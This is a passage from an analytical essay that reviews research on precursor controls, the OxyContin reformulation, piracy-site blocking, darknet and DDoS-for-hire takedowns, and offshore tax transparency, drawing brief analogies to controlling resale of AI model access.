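The operation worked as well as it did because a few companies supplied most of the precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia credit this "highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted by the security specialist Adam Shostack in *It's hard to change a market*), and doubted that the government could do the same to cocaine or heroin, which come from more scattered sources. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013 draft; journal version 2014) ranks the shortage among the largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years, so the episode is a poor guide to what ordinary enforcement achieves.

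Later controls seem to have followed the same pattern, but more weakly. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, reviewed the research and concluded that precursor controls were probably worthwhile at first, until illegal producers adjusted. The burden on legitimate buyers continues after the benefits have faded.

### Restrictions on cold medicines

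Congress restricted methamphetamine precursors one form at a time. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but left out tablets and other processed forms. In 1993 Congress restricted over-the-counter ephedrine products. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on sales but exempted cold tablets sold in blister packs. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each law led methamphetamine producers to switch to a source that was still unregulated. By the early 2000s many American laboratories were extracting pseudoephedrine from cold medicines such as Sudafed.

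Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted these medicines too. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and customers could buy only a limited amount, typically 9 grams in 30 days. Most of these states required customers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a log of buyers. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that already had a law with changes in states that did not. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, or about five fewer discoveries a month in a state that had averaged 14. The number fell by 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for those that could make between two and eight ounces at a time, and 22% for larger ones, though the last figure could be due to chance.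 The laboratories' combined production capacity within a state fell by about 26%. The number of laboratories showed no sign of recovering in the first year.

These figures count only laboratories the police knew about, so they have the same weakness as a count of banned accounts. The true reduction was probably greater than 36%, because some police forces visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the shops' logs, which may have helped them find a larger share of the remaining laboratories.

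Methamphetamine use did not fall when the number of laboratories did. Dobkin and colleagues found no effect on positive drug tests at work or in hospitals, or on drug arrests. They estimated that the price changed by less than $3 from an average of $49 a gram, and that purity rose slightly if it changed at all. Hospital patients didn't test positive more often for opioids, cocaine or marijuana, so there is no sign that users turned to other drugs.

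Imports from Mexico are the likely explanation. According to one official estimate, large laboratories, most of them in Mexico, at first supplied 80% of methamphetamine. Their share fell to 65% just before the state laws and returned to 80% afterwards. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

The laws may also have removed too little of the drug for the tests to show a change. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that laboratories with a capacity of less than 10 pounds supplied 35% of American consumption in 2004. If their output fell by 26%, the country lost about 9% of its supply. The workplace tests could rule out a change of more than about 10% in the share of workers testing positive, so a 9% loss with no replacement might have gone unnoticed. The tests are also poor at measuring how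 much people take. They detect methamphetamine for three to five days, and a user who halves the dose shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours.

Comparing states could also miss the effect of closing laboratories that supplied neighbouring states, because supply would fall in both places. The national figures contain some hints of this. Average purity dropped sharply at the end of 2005, although it had made other large swings before the laws. The share of hospital patients testing positive had been rising since 2002, but it began falling at around the same time and was back to its early-2002 level by the end of 2007. Dobkin and colleagues attribute these movements to changes common to all states, because they didn't follow the dates of individual laws. A shortage that spread across state lines could look the same, as could a change in Mexico unrelated to American pharmacies.

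The fall in the number of laboratories was therefore larger than any fall in use, but the lost supply may not have been fully replaced. Closing laboratories was worthwhile in any case, because making methamphetamine produces toxic waste and can start fires.

A difference in coverage may explain why the results in 1995 differed from those after 2004. The 1995 action hit suppliers on whom much of the market depended. The cold-medicine rules mainly affected small American producers and did not apply to laboratories in Mexico. Even the small producers kept going by sending groups of people from shop to shop to buy amounts below the legal limit, a practice known as smurfing.

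New suppliers may also be more dangerous than the ones they replace. The Czech Republic, where small producers supplied an established methamphetamine market, also restricted precursors. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved afterwards, with no clear benefit in arrests or non-fatal poisonings.

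### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. People who misused it often crushed the pill and swallowed, inhaled or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. It immediately replaced the old one, according to Penn LDI's *Opioid Epidemic*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute. Patients could still take the pill as their doctors intended. (An AI provider attempts something similar when it alters a model's outputs to make them less useful for training a copy.)

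The new pill arrived everywhere in the United States at once, so researchers had no unaffected state to use as a control. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Heroin deaths rose most in the states with the most misuse, as expected if the new pill pushed people towards heroin, and the difference appeared immediately after the reformulation. The estimates imply that the reformulation caused most, and perhaps all, of the increase in heroin overdoses between 2010 and 2013.

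Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also used timing, applying structural-break tests to find the dates at which trends changed. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths rose more in areas where people had already had more access to heroin and prescription opioids.

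Heroin dealers may have been expanding into the same areas anyway, but such expansion would normally be gradual, so it fits poorly with a sudden change in the month after the new pill appeared. The comparison of states by past OxyContin misuse also counts against this explanation. Dealers could have happened to expand most in the states with the most misuse, but the timing would also have had to match.

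Deaths from prescription opioids nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. The new pill prevented some such deaths, but Evans and colleagues found no reduction in deaths from opioids and heroin combined, because a heroin death replaced each one prevented. Measured in deaths, the diversion ratio was about one. Alpert and colleagues likewise found less evidence of a fall in overall opioid deaths than of a rise in heroin deaths. They suggest that some users switched to other opioids, including fentanyl, a synthetic drug more dangerous than heroin.

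The reformulation made OxyContin harder to misuse, but people who were already dependent still wanted opioids and faced withdrawal if they stopped. Heroin was cheap and had similar effects. It was also more dangerous, because street heroin varies in strength from one purchase to the next, while a pharmacy pill contains a known dose. Many users also inject heroin, which can spread infections.

A policy can therefore reduce the number of people who misuse opioids and still increase deaths. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a pill and 5 of them die each year. After the pill is reformulated, 700 give up opioids altogether, but 300 switch to a drug that is four times as deadly, and 6 of them die each year. Misuse has fallen by 70%, but deaths have risen by 20%. This is the net-effect formula with deaths in place of usefulness. Deaths increase if more than a quarter of users switch to a drug this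 deadly.

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning helps interpret the result of Evans and colleagues. Heroin deaths replaced opioid deaths one for one, so if heroin was the deadlier drug, fewer people must have taken it up than stopped misusing the pill. In this simple model, the number of people misusing opioids fell but the number of deaths did not change.

### Did fewer people become addicted?

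The best argument for the new pill is that it could keep people from starting to misuse opioids. A person who never gets into the habit of crushing pills has no reason to look for heroin when the pills change. If the new pill deterred enough people, it could eventually prevent more deaths than it caused among existing users. The early studies covered too short a period to test this.

Later researchers expected fewer people to start misusing OxyContin and become dependent, which would reduce overdoses over time. Overdoses kept rising instead, so the expected benefit was not visible in the total.

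Deaths could have risen even if fewer people were becoming addicted, because fentanyl made opioid use deadlier. But dealers who had gained customers among former OxyContin users could also sell to people who had never taken the pill, some of whom might not otherwise have started using opioids. In that case, the fall in new OxyContin misuse would overstate the fall in new addiction. To measure the effect on addiction, researchers would need to know how many people became dependent on any opioid each year, including those who began with heroin or fentanyl.

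American policymakers continued to favour pills that are harder to misuse. By the time Evans and colleagues summarised their results for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the Food and Drug Administration had made developing such pills a national priority. Five states required insurers to pay for them, and legislators in 15 others had proposed similar laws. Evans and colleagues warned that the benefits are "easily undone" when substitutes are readily available. Abby Alpert told the American Economic Association, which published her team's study, that treating addiction might work better than restricting a single drug. Treatment reduces a person's demand for all opioids, so it doesn't push anyone from one opioid to another.

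## Takedowns of piracy sites, darknet markets and DDoS-for-hire services

When a piracy site is shut down, its users can switch to another within a minute, whereas a heroin user who loses a dealer has to find a new one in person. The site's operator can often put a copy online the next day. The trade in access to AI models is similar in both respects. In that trade, relay services known as transfer stations pool accounts and resell access to users whom the provider does not serve.

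Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns on film piracy, drug sales on hidden websites, and paid cyberattacks. Closing a single site usually had little lasting effect. Closing many at once tended to do more, but the measured effects lasted only weeks or months.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites since 2011. The provider stops translating the site's name into an address, so its customers' browsers can't find the site. The films stay online, and customers can still reach them through another site, a copy of the blocked site under a new name, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

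*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of blocking. In May 2012 internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, with a reported 3.7 million users. The courts added 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The orders covered six providers with 98% of the market.

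As with the new OxyContin pill, almost everyone in the country lost access at the same time, so Danaher and colleagues used the same approach and compared people by how much they had previously used the blocked sites. A larger rise in legal viewing among heavy users would suggest that the block caused it, rather than something like the growing popularity of Netflix.

The data came from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. For the 2014 round, the researchers had individual records for 24,620 people over seven months. For the earlier rounds, the company would release only averages for ten groups of people, sorted by how often they had visited the blocked sites. The table below gives the estimated effects on people who had used those sites. Torrent sites help users download files from one another, while cyberlockers store the files themselves.

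| Round | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | More visits to torrent sites | More visits | No lasting change |
| 2013, 19 sites | Fewer visits to cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | More visits | 8% more visits |
| 2014, 53 sites | Fewer visits | No clear change | 7–12% more visits |

In 2014, the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites, who had visited them at least 50 times a month, increased their visits to paid streaming sites from 1.0 to 3.2 a month. People who had hardly used the blocked sites increased theirs from 1.5 to 2.2. The average gain was much smaller, at 7–12%, or about one additional streaming session per affected person every four to six months. The same people made several fewer visits to the blocked sites every month, so very little of the lost piracy became legal viewing.

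Danaher and colleagues considered two reasons why blocking many sites might work better than blocking one. It could frighten people by making enforcement look more serious, or it could force them to search for an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk downloading a virus. The 2013 results favour the second explanation. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of piracy site, but only cyberlockers lost visitors. Several of the blocked sites had linked to films stored on cyberlockers, so the block made those films harder to find but did not hide the files on torrent sites.

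The figures for The Pirate Bay suggest that even blocking that site alone may have reduced piracy somewhat. In the group that had used it most, monthly visits to the site fell from 231 to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, which offset only about one in ten of the lost visits. That share rises to about one in six if, without the block, visits to other torrent sites would have fallen in line with the general trend that summer. Visit counts can't establish how many fewer films this group watched illegally, because a person can download several films in one visit and people who were unusually active in the spring would probably have slowed down anyway.

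The three rounds differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost a piracy site in 2013 or 2014 had a more established legal service to turn to. Blocking 53 sites didn't clearly increase legal viewing more than blocking 19. In 2014, heavy users' visits to unblocked piracy sites were already falling before the block, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much of the later fall the block caused. Their data end three months after each round. The increase in legal viewing had not faded by then, but they acknowledge that it could have faded later, once people found new piracy sites they trusted.

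The film industry has an interest in these results, and the Motion Picture Association of America gave unrestricted funding to the research programme behind the study. The researchers report that they worked without outside control. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says the arrangement guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds with the studios' data.

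### Megaupload and kino.to

Authorities can also shut down a piracy site by seizing its servers and domain name. Whether this removes any films depends on where the films are stored.

Megaupload was a cyberlocker with more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. When it closed, other piracy sites' links to its files stopped working. According to the literature review by Danaher and colleagues, Danaher and Smith (2014) found that the shutdown raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5–8.5%. A later study of the shutdown found that cinema revenue rose for large films but fell for small independent ones.

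The German site kino.to mainly listed links to films stored elsewhere. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) found that closing it did not increase legal viewing. Users went to other piracy sites and new ones opened, so the same audience was spread over more sites. A repeat of the operation would have had to target more of them.

An operator can rebuild a list of links far more easily than 25 petabytes of films, which probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. Still, the shutdowns affected different countries, and the studies measured different outcomes. Danaher and colleagues studied three blocks in one country partly because they thought comparisons like this one could not isolate the cause.

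### Darknet markets and Operation Bayonet

A darknet market is a website where independent vendors sell drugs and other illegal goods, and which can be reached only through software that hides its users' locations. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used Bitcoin payments to follow trade on 31 large markets between 2013 and 2019. Total trade fell only temporarily after a market closed, because its users quickly moved to markets that were still open. Some markets closed because of police raids, and others because of exit scams, in which administrators vanish with their customers' money. The study left open whether raids and scams affect migration differently.

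*Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes how darknet trade increased after police closed the market Silk Road in 2013, and again after they closed its successor in 2014. One sociologist linked the increase to press coverage, from which potential customers may have learned that such markets existed.

In 2017 the American and Dutch police tried to take advantage of displacement in Operation Bayonet. Dutch police had secretly taken over Hansa, a smaller market, and were posing as its administrators. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing that it was responsible. According to the American government, more than 40,000 vendors had used AlphaBay to sell to over 200,000 buyers. Many of these users fled to Hansa, where the police had turned off the encryption of private messages and could read buyers' street addresses. After 27 days in control,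 the Dutch police closed Hansa and revealed what they had done. A presentation published by the Council of Europe lists displacement as the operation's intended effect.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for the vendors on Dream Market, which became the leading market after the operation. Its forum had been gaining about 20 users a day in 2017, but from July it gained more than 60 a day, and on some days 180. They then searched for the past accounts of all 220 vendors who registered on the forum in July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both, while the other 40% had no traceable history.

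Darknet vendors prove who they are mainly with a username and a PGP key, a cryptographic key used to sign messages. Among the 131 vendors with a traceable past, two-thirds had kept both, a fifth had changed only the key, 8% had changed only the name and 6% had changed both. The researchers could identify some of those who had changed both, for example because they had registered the new key with an old email address.

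Vendors who concealed their past more carefully would appear among the 40% with no history. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these were former Hansa or AlphaBay vendors who gave up months or years of good reviews to avoid arrest. Van Wegberg told The Next Web (2017) that vendors' behaviour changed strikingly after the police made the sting public. This fits their explanation, but some of the vendors with no history could have been new to the business. The small number of known arrivals from Hansa is also weak evidence that vendors were afraid, because Hansa was a minor market with fewer vendors. Those who left could have moved to markets that the researchers did not study.

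*Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web* (Chua, 2021) examines how each of the operation's two stages affected trust on Dream Market. It measures trust by how much vendors gain from a good reputation, which should matter more when buyers trust a market less. The closure of AlphaBay had no significant effect on trust, but the police's impersonation of Hansa's administrators significantly reduced it.

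Damage to trust may outlast the loss of a site because a site is easier to replace. An administrator can set up another market but cannot easily prove that the police aren't running it. The doubt extends to markets the police have never touched, a form of diffusion of benefits. A vendor who adopts a new identity in response also loses the reviews that persuaded strangers to pay in advance. If enough vendors do this, buyers have fewer established sellers to choose from, and a swindler can more easily pass for an experienced vendor who changed identity as a precaution.

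None of these studies shows how long the damage lasted. By 2025, the darknet trade could again recover quickly from a closure. When the market Archetyp went offline that June, vendors reappeared on forums within hours and began moving to two other markets, according to the Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. Archetyp had encouraged vendors to carry their reputations between markets with signed messages that linked their new accounts to their old ones. A signature proves that a vendor holds the same key as before, which helps buyers avoid impostors, but buyers can't tell from it who runs the new market or whether the police have arrested the vendor and taken the key.

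### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Customers need almost no technical skill, and many are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Researchers can count these attacks more accurately than most crimes. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers set up decoys that look like these computers and record the victims. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used almost three years of these records to model the normal trend and seasonal pattern in attacks. It found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the level the model predicted, all of which began close to a police action or a publicised court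 case. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to two later waves of takedowns, using four sources of attack data. The table gives the main results for closures from both studies.

| Date | What closed | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The booter section of HackForums, a hacking forum | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, one large booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
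| December 2018 | 15 domains, alongside three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | 49 domains, alongside seven arrests | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | 13 domains | No clear fall | None |

The closure of a single section of HackForums had the longest-lasting effect. Many booters advertised there, so losing it made it harder for the whole trade to reach customers. However, police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the preceding two months, which may have contributed to this effect.

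Webstresser also sold attacks to other booters, which resold them. Several smaller services disappeared along with it, but new ones began to appear after a couple of weeks. The takedown reduced the total number of attacks, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge for the Dutch police's leading role in the operation.

Before the operation of December 2018, three large booters and many small ones shared the market. The FBI closed two of the large ones, and the third ended up with about 60% of a smaller market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name. After that, the decoys continued to record a fairly flat number of attacks, but the totals booters published on their own sites rose. Collier and colleagues believe booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic directly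 to the victim and bypass the decoys. A researcher using only the decoy data would have missed this change and overestimated how long the operation's effect lasted.

In a larger operation in December 2022, police in several countries seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then working, and sent visitors to a warning page. Twenty-five of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under nearly the same name. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, mostly from booters they had already hit in December. All 11 affected services came back, half of them within 42 hours. Some operators had bought spare domains in advance, and those hit by both seizures took less time to get a newly registered domain working after the second.

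The returning sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers turned to new booters or other methods. They also found that about a quarter of visitors to the seized sites visited more than one, which means many customers already knew of other sites.

Even the initial fall may not have been entirely due to the police. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources also recorded a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. All four recorded one in December 2022, so the operation probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit.

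The 2022 operation closed far more services than the one in 2018, but its effect seems to have been shorter. The difference is uncertain because Collier and colleagues estimated that the 2018 recovery took at least ten weeks, while Vu and colleagues describe it as having taken about as long as the later one. One possible reason for a shorter effect is that the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both of the later waves. In 2018 the police had removed two of the three largest, so they may have covered more of the market with fewer seizures. Most of the later recovery came from small new booters, whereas in 2018 the surviving large booter had absorbed the lost customers. This suggests that the trade had become easier to enter or that demand had spread out.

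A short effect can still be useful if it is well timed. Police generally time these operations for Christmas because they expect more gaming, and more attacks, over the holidays. Six weeks of fewer attacks from mid-December covers the whole Christmas break, but researchers have often recorded declines around Christmas, so it is uncertain how many additional attacks there would have been to prevent.

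The operations also drove out some operators for good. Twenty-three of the 48 booters from the first wave never returned, and a few operators tried to sell their code or find ordinary programming work. In slides about their research, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage the servers, because the work requires some skill but is tedious and low-status. An operator making modest profits may not want to rebuild a booter every few months.

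Payments were another weak point. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, the services began accepting Bitcoin instead. According to research that Collier and colleagues cite, only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. The booter probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators, but having to obtain Bitcoin seems to have stopped many of its customers from buying there. Some may have gone to another booter that still accepted PayPal.

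### Warning the customers

Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reduce demand without closing any services. From late December 2017 to June 2018 it paid for Google advertisements that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters, warning them that DDoS attacks were illegal. Many customers had believed that buying an attack was lawful or that nobody would enforce the law.

Attacks on British targets grew steadily during 2017. Relative to each country's level in June 2016, they grew about 60% as fast as attacks on American targets. While the advertisements ran, growth stopped in Britain and accelerated in the United States. The number of attacks on a country is only a rough guide to how many people there buy them, but Collier and colleagues argue that attackers and victims tend to live in the same country, partly because many play the same games.

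The United States is a reasonable comparison, since customers in the two countries use many of the same forums and booters. A British court had sentenced a young man for his part in a large booter just before the advertisements began, which could also have discouraged people in Britain. But the sentence seems unlikely to explain six months without growth, because Collier and colleagues detected a fall in attacks for only three weeks after it.

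The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks on British targets rose again soon after it ended. Similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed short-term results. Similarly, the literature review by Danaher and colleagues reports that a Swedish law that made it easier to take file sharers to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but that sales returned to normal once enforcement became lax.

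Like addiction treatment, warnings reduce demand, so they should cause less displacement than closures. But they have to reach each new group of potential customers, and the British advertisements did so only while the agency was paying for them. Later, but before the takedowns of December 2022, the agency set up fake booters, let visitors register and then told them they had been dealing with the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months but were mostly inactive within about a week of their peak.

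Vu and colleagues found signs of a slower change in attitudes. Five years earlier, HackForums users had mostly dismissed the British police as incompetent. By 2023 they were warning one another about fake booters and the risk of arrest, and hardly anyone still claimed the attacks were legal. The evidence comes from a fairly small number of posts on a forum that had already banned booter advertising and was no longer a major source of customers, so it may not represent people still buying attacks.

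## Bank secrecy and offshore deposits

Governments have run two campaigns against tax evasion through foreign banks since 2009. The first made tax havens sign agreements to share information with some countries, and evaders moved money to havens that had no agreement with their own country. In the second, most havens began reporting on nearly all their foreign customers at about the same time. Neither campaign brought much money home, but far less offshore money was hidden from tax authorities after the second.

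Holding money abroad is legal if the owner declares the income at home. French banks report their customers' interest and dividends to the French tax authority, so a customer who leaves this income off a tax return will be caught. Swiss banks used not to report this income. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that owners failed to declare 90–95% of the financial wealth in tax havens around 2007.

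### Treaties on request

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. All of them agreed within five days, and they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of those treaties were with other havens (*The End of Bank Secrecy*, 2014). These counted towards the 12 but did nothing for the countries losing tax revenue. By mid-2011 Johannesen and Zucman, who wrote the paper, counted 1,025 treaties and changes in law that allowed a haven to share information with another country, out of around 11,000 needed for a complete network.

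The treaties were also weak because a government could ask only about a specific taxpayer and needed documented grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

One of France's richest people had two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, when France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009. In a taped conversation, the owner's wealth manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

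### Where the deposits went

Johannesen and Zucman found that many other evaders had moved money in the same way. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects banking statistics from the main financial centers, gave them confidential figures for 13 havens. The data showed how much the residents of each country had deposited in each haven, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated the equation

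log(Depositsᵢⱼ) = α + β × Signedᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ + θ + ε

for each quarter, where i is the depositors' country and j the haven. "Signed" is 1 once the two have a treaty and 0 before. The term γ removes lasting differences between pairs of countries, and θ removes shocks that affect every pair in the same quarter, such as the financial crisis. The last term, ε, is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β implies that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%.

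Some of these deposits belonged to multinational companies, which the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned about half of the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%.

The rest mostly went to other havens. Total deposits in havens remained around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, and deposits in other countries followed a similar trend. Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60%. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty, but had no clear effect in havens with which it already had one.

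These results allow a rough estimate of the diversion ratio. If a haven holds 10% of a country's offshore deposits, one version of the regression implies that a treaty reduces deposits there by about 14%, or 1.4% of the country's offshore total. Deposits in the other havens rise by an average of 1.2%, or about 1.1% of the total. On these figures, roughly four-fifths of the lost deposits reappeared in other havens, though the margin of error is wide.

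The treaties seem to have caused the fall in deposits in the havens that signed. Treaties were no more likely between countries and havens where deposits had been growing slowly, and they had no effect on deposits from foreign banks, which don't evade personal income tax. The evidence that deposits moved between havens is weaker than the evidence that they fell after a treaty. Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the movement when they allowed for every change specific to a country or a haven in a given year.

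Evaders could also have left their money in place and started paying tax on it. Swiss data can be used to check this, because Europeans with Swiss accounts could avoid a special tax on their interest by declaring it at home. In 2011 French residents declared about 10% of their Swiss interest. The share that Europeans declared had risen since 2006, but no faster among residents of countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than among other Europeans.

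### Companies that hide the owner

The BIS figures classify deposits by the nominal owner's country, which could undermine these results. If a French saver opens a Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, the figures record the deposit as Panamanian. French deposits in Switzerland might therefore have fallen because French owners put their accounts in the names of such companies, without moving any money. In 2011, almost a quarter of all deposits in havens officially belonged to residents of other havens, mostly because of this practice.

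Johannesen and Zucman tested this possibility by looking at deposits in each haven that were registered to other havens. If French owners had only put their Swiss accounts in the name of a company in another haven, these deposits should have grown after Switzerland signed a treaty with France. Instead, they shrank by 0.7% for each treaty that the haven holding them signed with a non-haven country. A company offered little protection because Swiss banks had to know who really owned an account and reveal the owner if France made a valid request.

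Owners who used companies may even have reacted more strongly than other depositors. If French residents owned a tenth of the deposits in Switzerland, both in their own names and through companies, the researchers' estimates imply that a treaty with France would have reduced their company deposits by about 45%. This calculation is fragile because nobody could observe who owned the companies.

Owners used companies to conceal their ownership of deposits when the rules allowed it. Under the European Union's 2005 Savings Directive, Switzerland and other cooperating havens taxed interest paid to European residents, but accounts held through companies were exempt. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharp drop that year in Swiss deposits belonging to Europeans and a matching rise in those registered to financial centers. The European deposits alone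 would have made it look as if the directive had driven money out of Switzerland.

### Automatic exchange of information

The United States took a different approach in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which took effect in 2014. It requires foreign banks to report the accounts of American citizens or face penalties. In 2014 other countries agreed on a similar system, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify customers who live abroad and send the local tax authority a report of their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling investments. Once a year that authority passes the information to the country where the customer lives, which doesn't need to suspect anyone first. Most offshore centers began sending data in 2017 or 2018, and more than 110 jurisdictions were applying the standard by October 2022. AI providers could share information about suspicious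 customers in a similar way.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared deposits in havens with those in other countries and found that the standard reduced haven deposits by 11.5%. The fall was close to the effect of a treaty after 2009, but it occurred across havens as a group. The United States, which has never joined the standard, emerged as an attractive place for the money. The study captured only the early reaction because its data ended in September 2017, according to a 2018 version of the paper.

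Total offshore wealth did not fall in the longer run. Faye and colleagues estimate that households had about $13 trillion in offshore deposits, shares, bonds and funds in 2023. The total had remained at around 10% of world GDP since 2001, with no major return of money to owners' home countries.

The wealth did move. Switzerland managed almost half of it before the financial crisis but only 22% in 2023. Between 2001 and 2023, Hong Kong's share rose from 4% to 20%, the United Kingdom's from 8% to 20%, and the United States' from 2% to 10%. Growing wealth in Asia would explain much of Hong Kong's rise even if nobody was avoiding the new rules. Moving money to Hong Kong also doesn't restore secrecy, because banks there report under the standard.

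The United States offers more secrecy because it receives detailed information through FATCA but gives other countries less in return. It was already an important destination before most havens started reporting. When Argentina offered an amnesty in 2016, 45% of the foreign bank deposits that its residents declared were in the United States. A large channel therefore lay outside the standard, but this figure doesn't measure how much money moved there because of the standard.

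The two campaigns differed in more than coverage. If the G20 had extended its treaties to every haven, evaders would have had fewer safe places to go, but tax authorities would still have had to know whom to ask about. The 2009 data are therefore better evidence on coverage alone, because the type of treaty stayed the same and evaders chose havens without a treaty over havens with one.

### How much wealth is still hidden

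Measuring where money is held can miss the main effect of automatic exchange. An account that stays in Switzerland is much less useful to a tax evader once the tax authority at home knows about it. In the net-effect formula, usefulness falls while quantity stays the same.

Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that owners evaded tax on about 27% of offshore financial wealth in 2022, compared with more than 90% before the reforms. The estimate depends on a test in Denmark, where researchers looked for households that owned a foreign account and transferred money to or from it in two successive years. These households must have had the account at the end of the first year, so the foreign bank should have reported it. Denmark had received no report in about 30% of cases.

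Alstadsæter and colleagues applied this 30% to the whole world and made three different assumptions about how much of the wealth was untaxed:

| Scenario | Untaxed part of unreported wealth | Untaxed part of reported wealth | Untaxed share of all offshore wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

All three scenarios show a large improvement, but they may be too optimistic because the Danish test covered only accounts in people's own names. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that companies and other entities had 3% of the reported accounts in 16 countries but 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities could match 82–96% of personal accounts to a taxpayer, but Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only 60% of companies that merely hold investments.

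Parrinello also cites a preliminary finding that banks in havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers believe is there. If 40% of offshore wealth went unreported, the untaxed share in the central scenario would be 36% instead of 27%, still far below its level before automatic exchange.

Some owners use the standard's exemptions to stay hidden. A bank must identify the people behind a "passive" company, which mostly holds investments, but not those behind an "active" one, which does ordinary business. The customer makes the initial declaration, and a bank that wants to keep the account might not question it. Banks can also leave reporting to smaller firms that manage the money. Leaked records from one Isle of Man bank showed that funds, trust companies and wealth managers, rather than the bank, had to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. Customers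 control some of these firms and so in effect report on themselves.

Evaders can also buy a second citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and tell the bank they live in their new country. The bank then reports the account to the wrong government. According to research that Parrinello cites, deposits in tax havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after those countries began selling it.

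Coverage also depends on where the owner lives. A country generally has to supply data under the standard to receive them, and many poorer countries lack the capacity to do so. Some havens have joined but choose not to share information with developing countries. The system offers a country that receives no reports little more than the old treaties did. Godar and Vergara (2026) note in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that upper-middle-income countries own a growing share of offshore wealth, which makes these gaps matter more now.

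### Property

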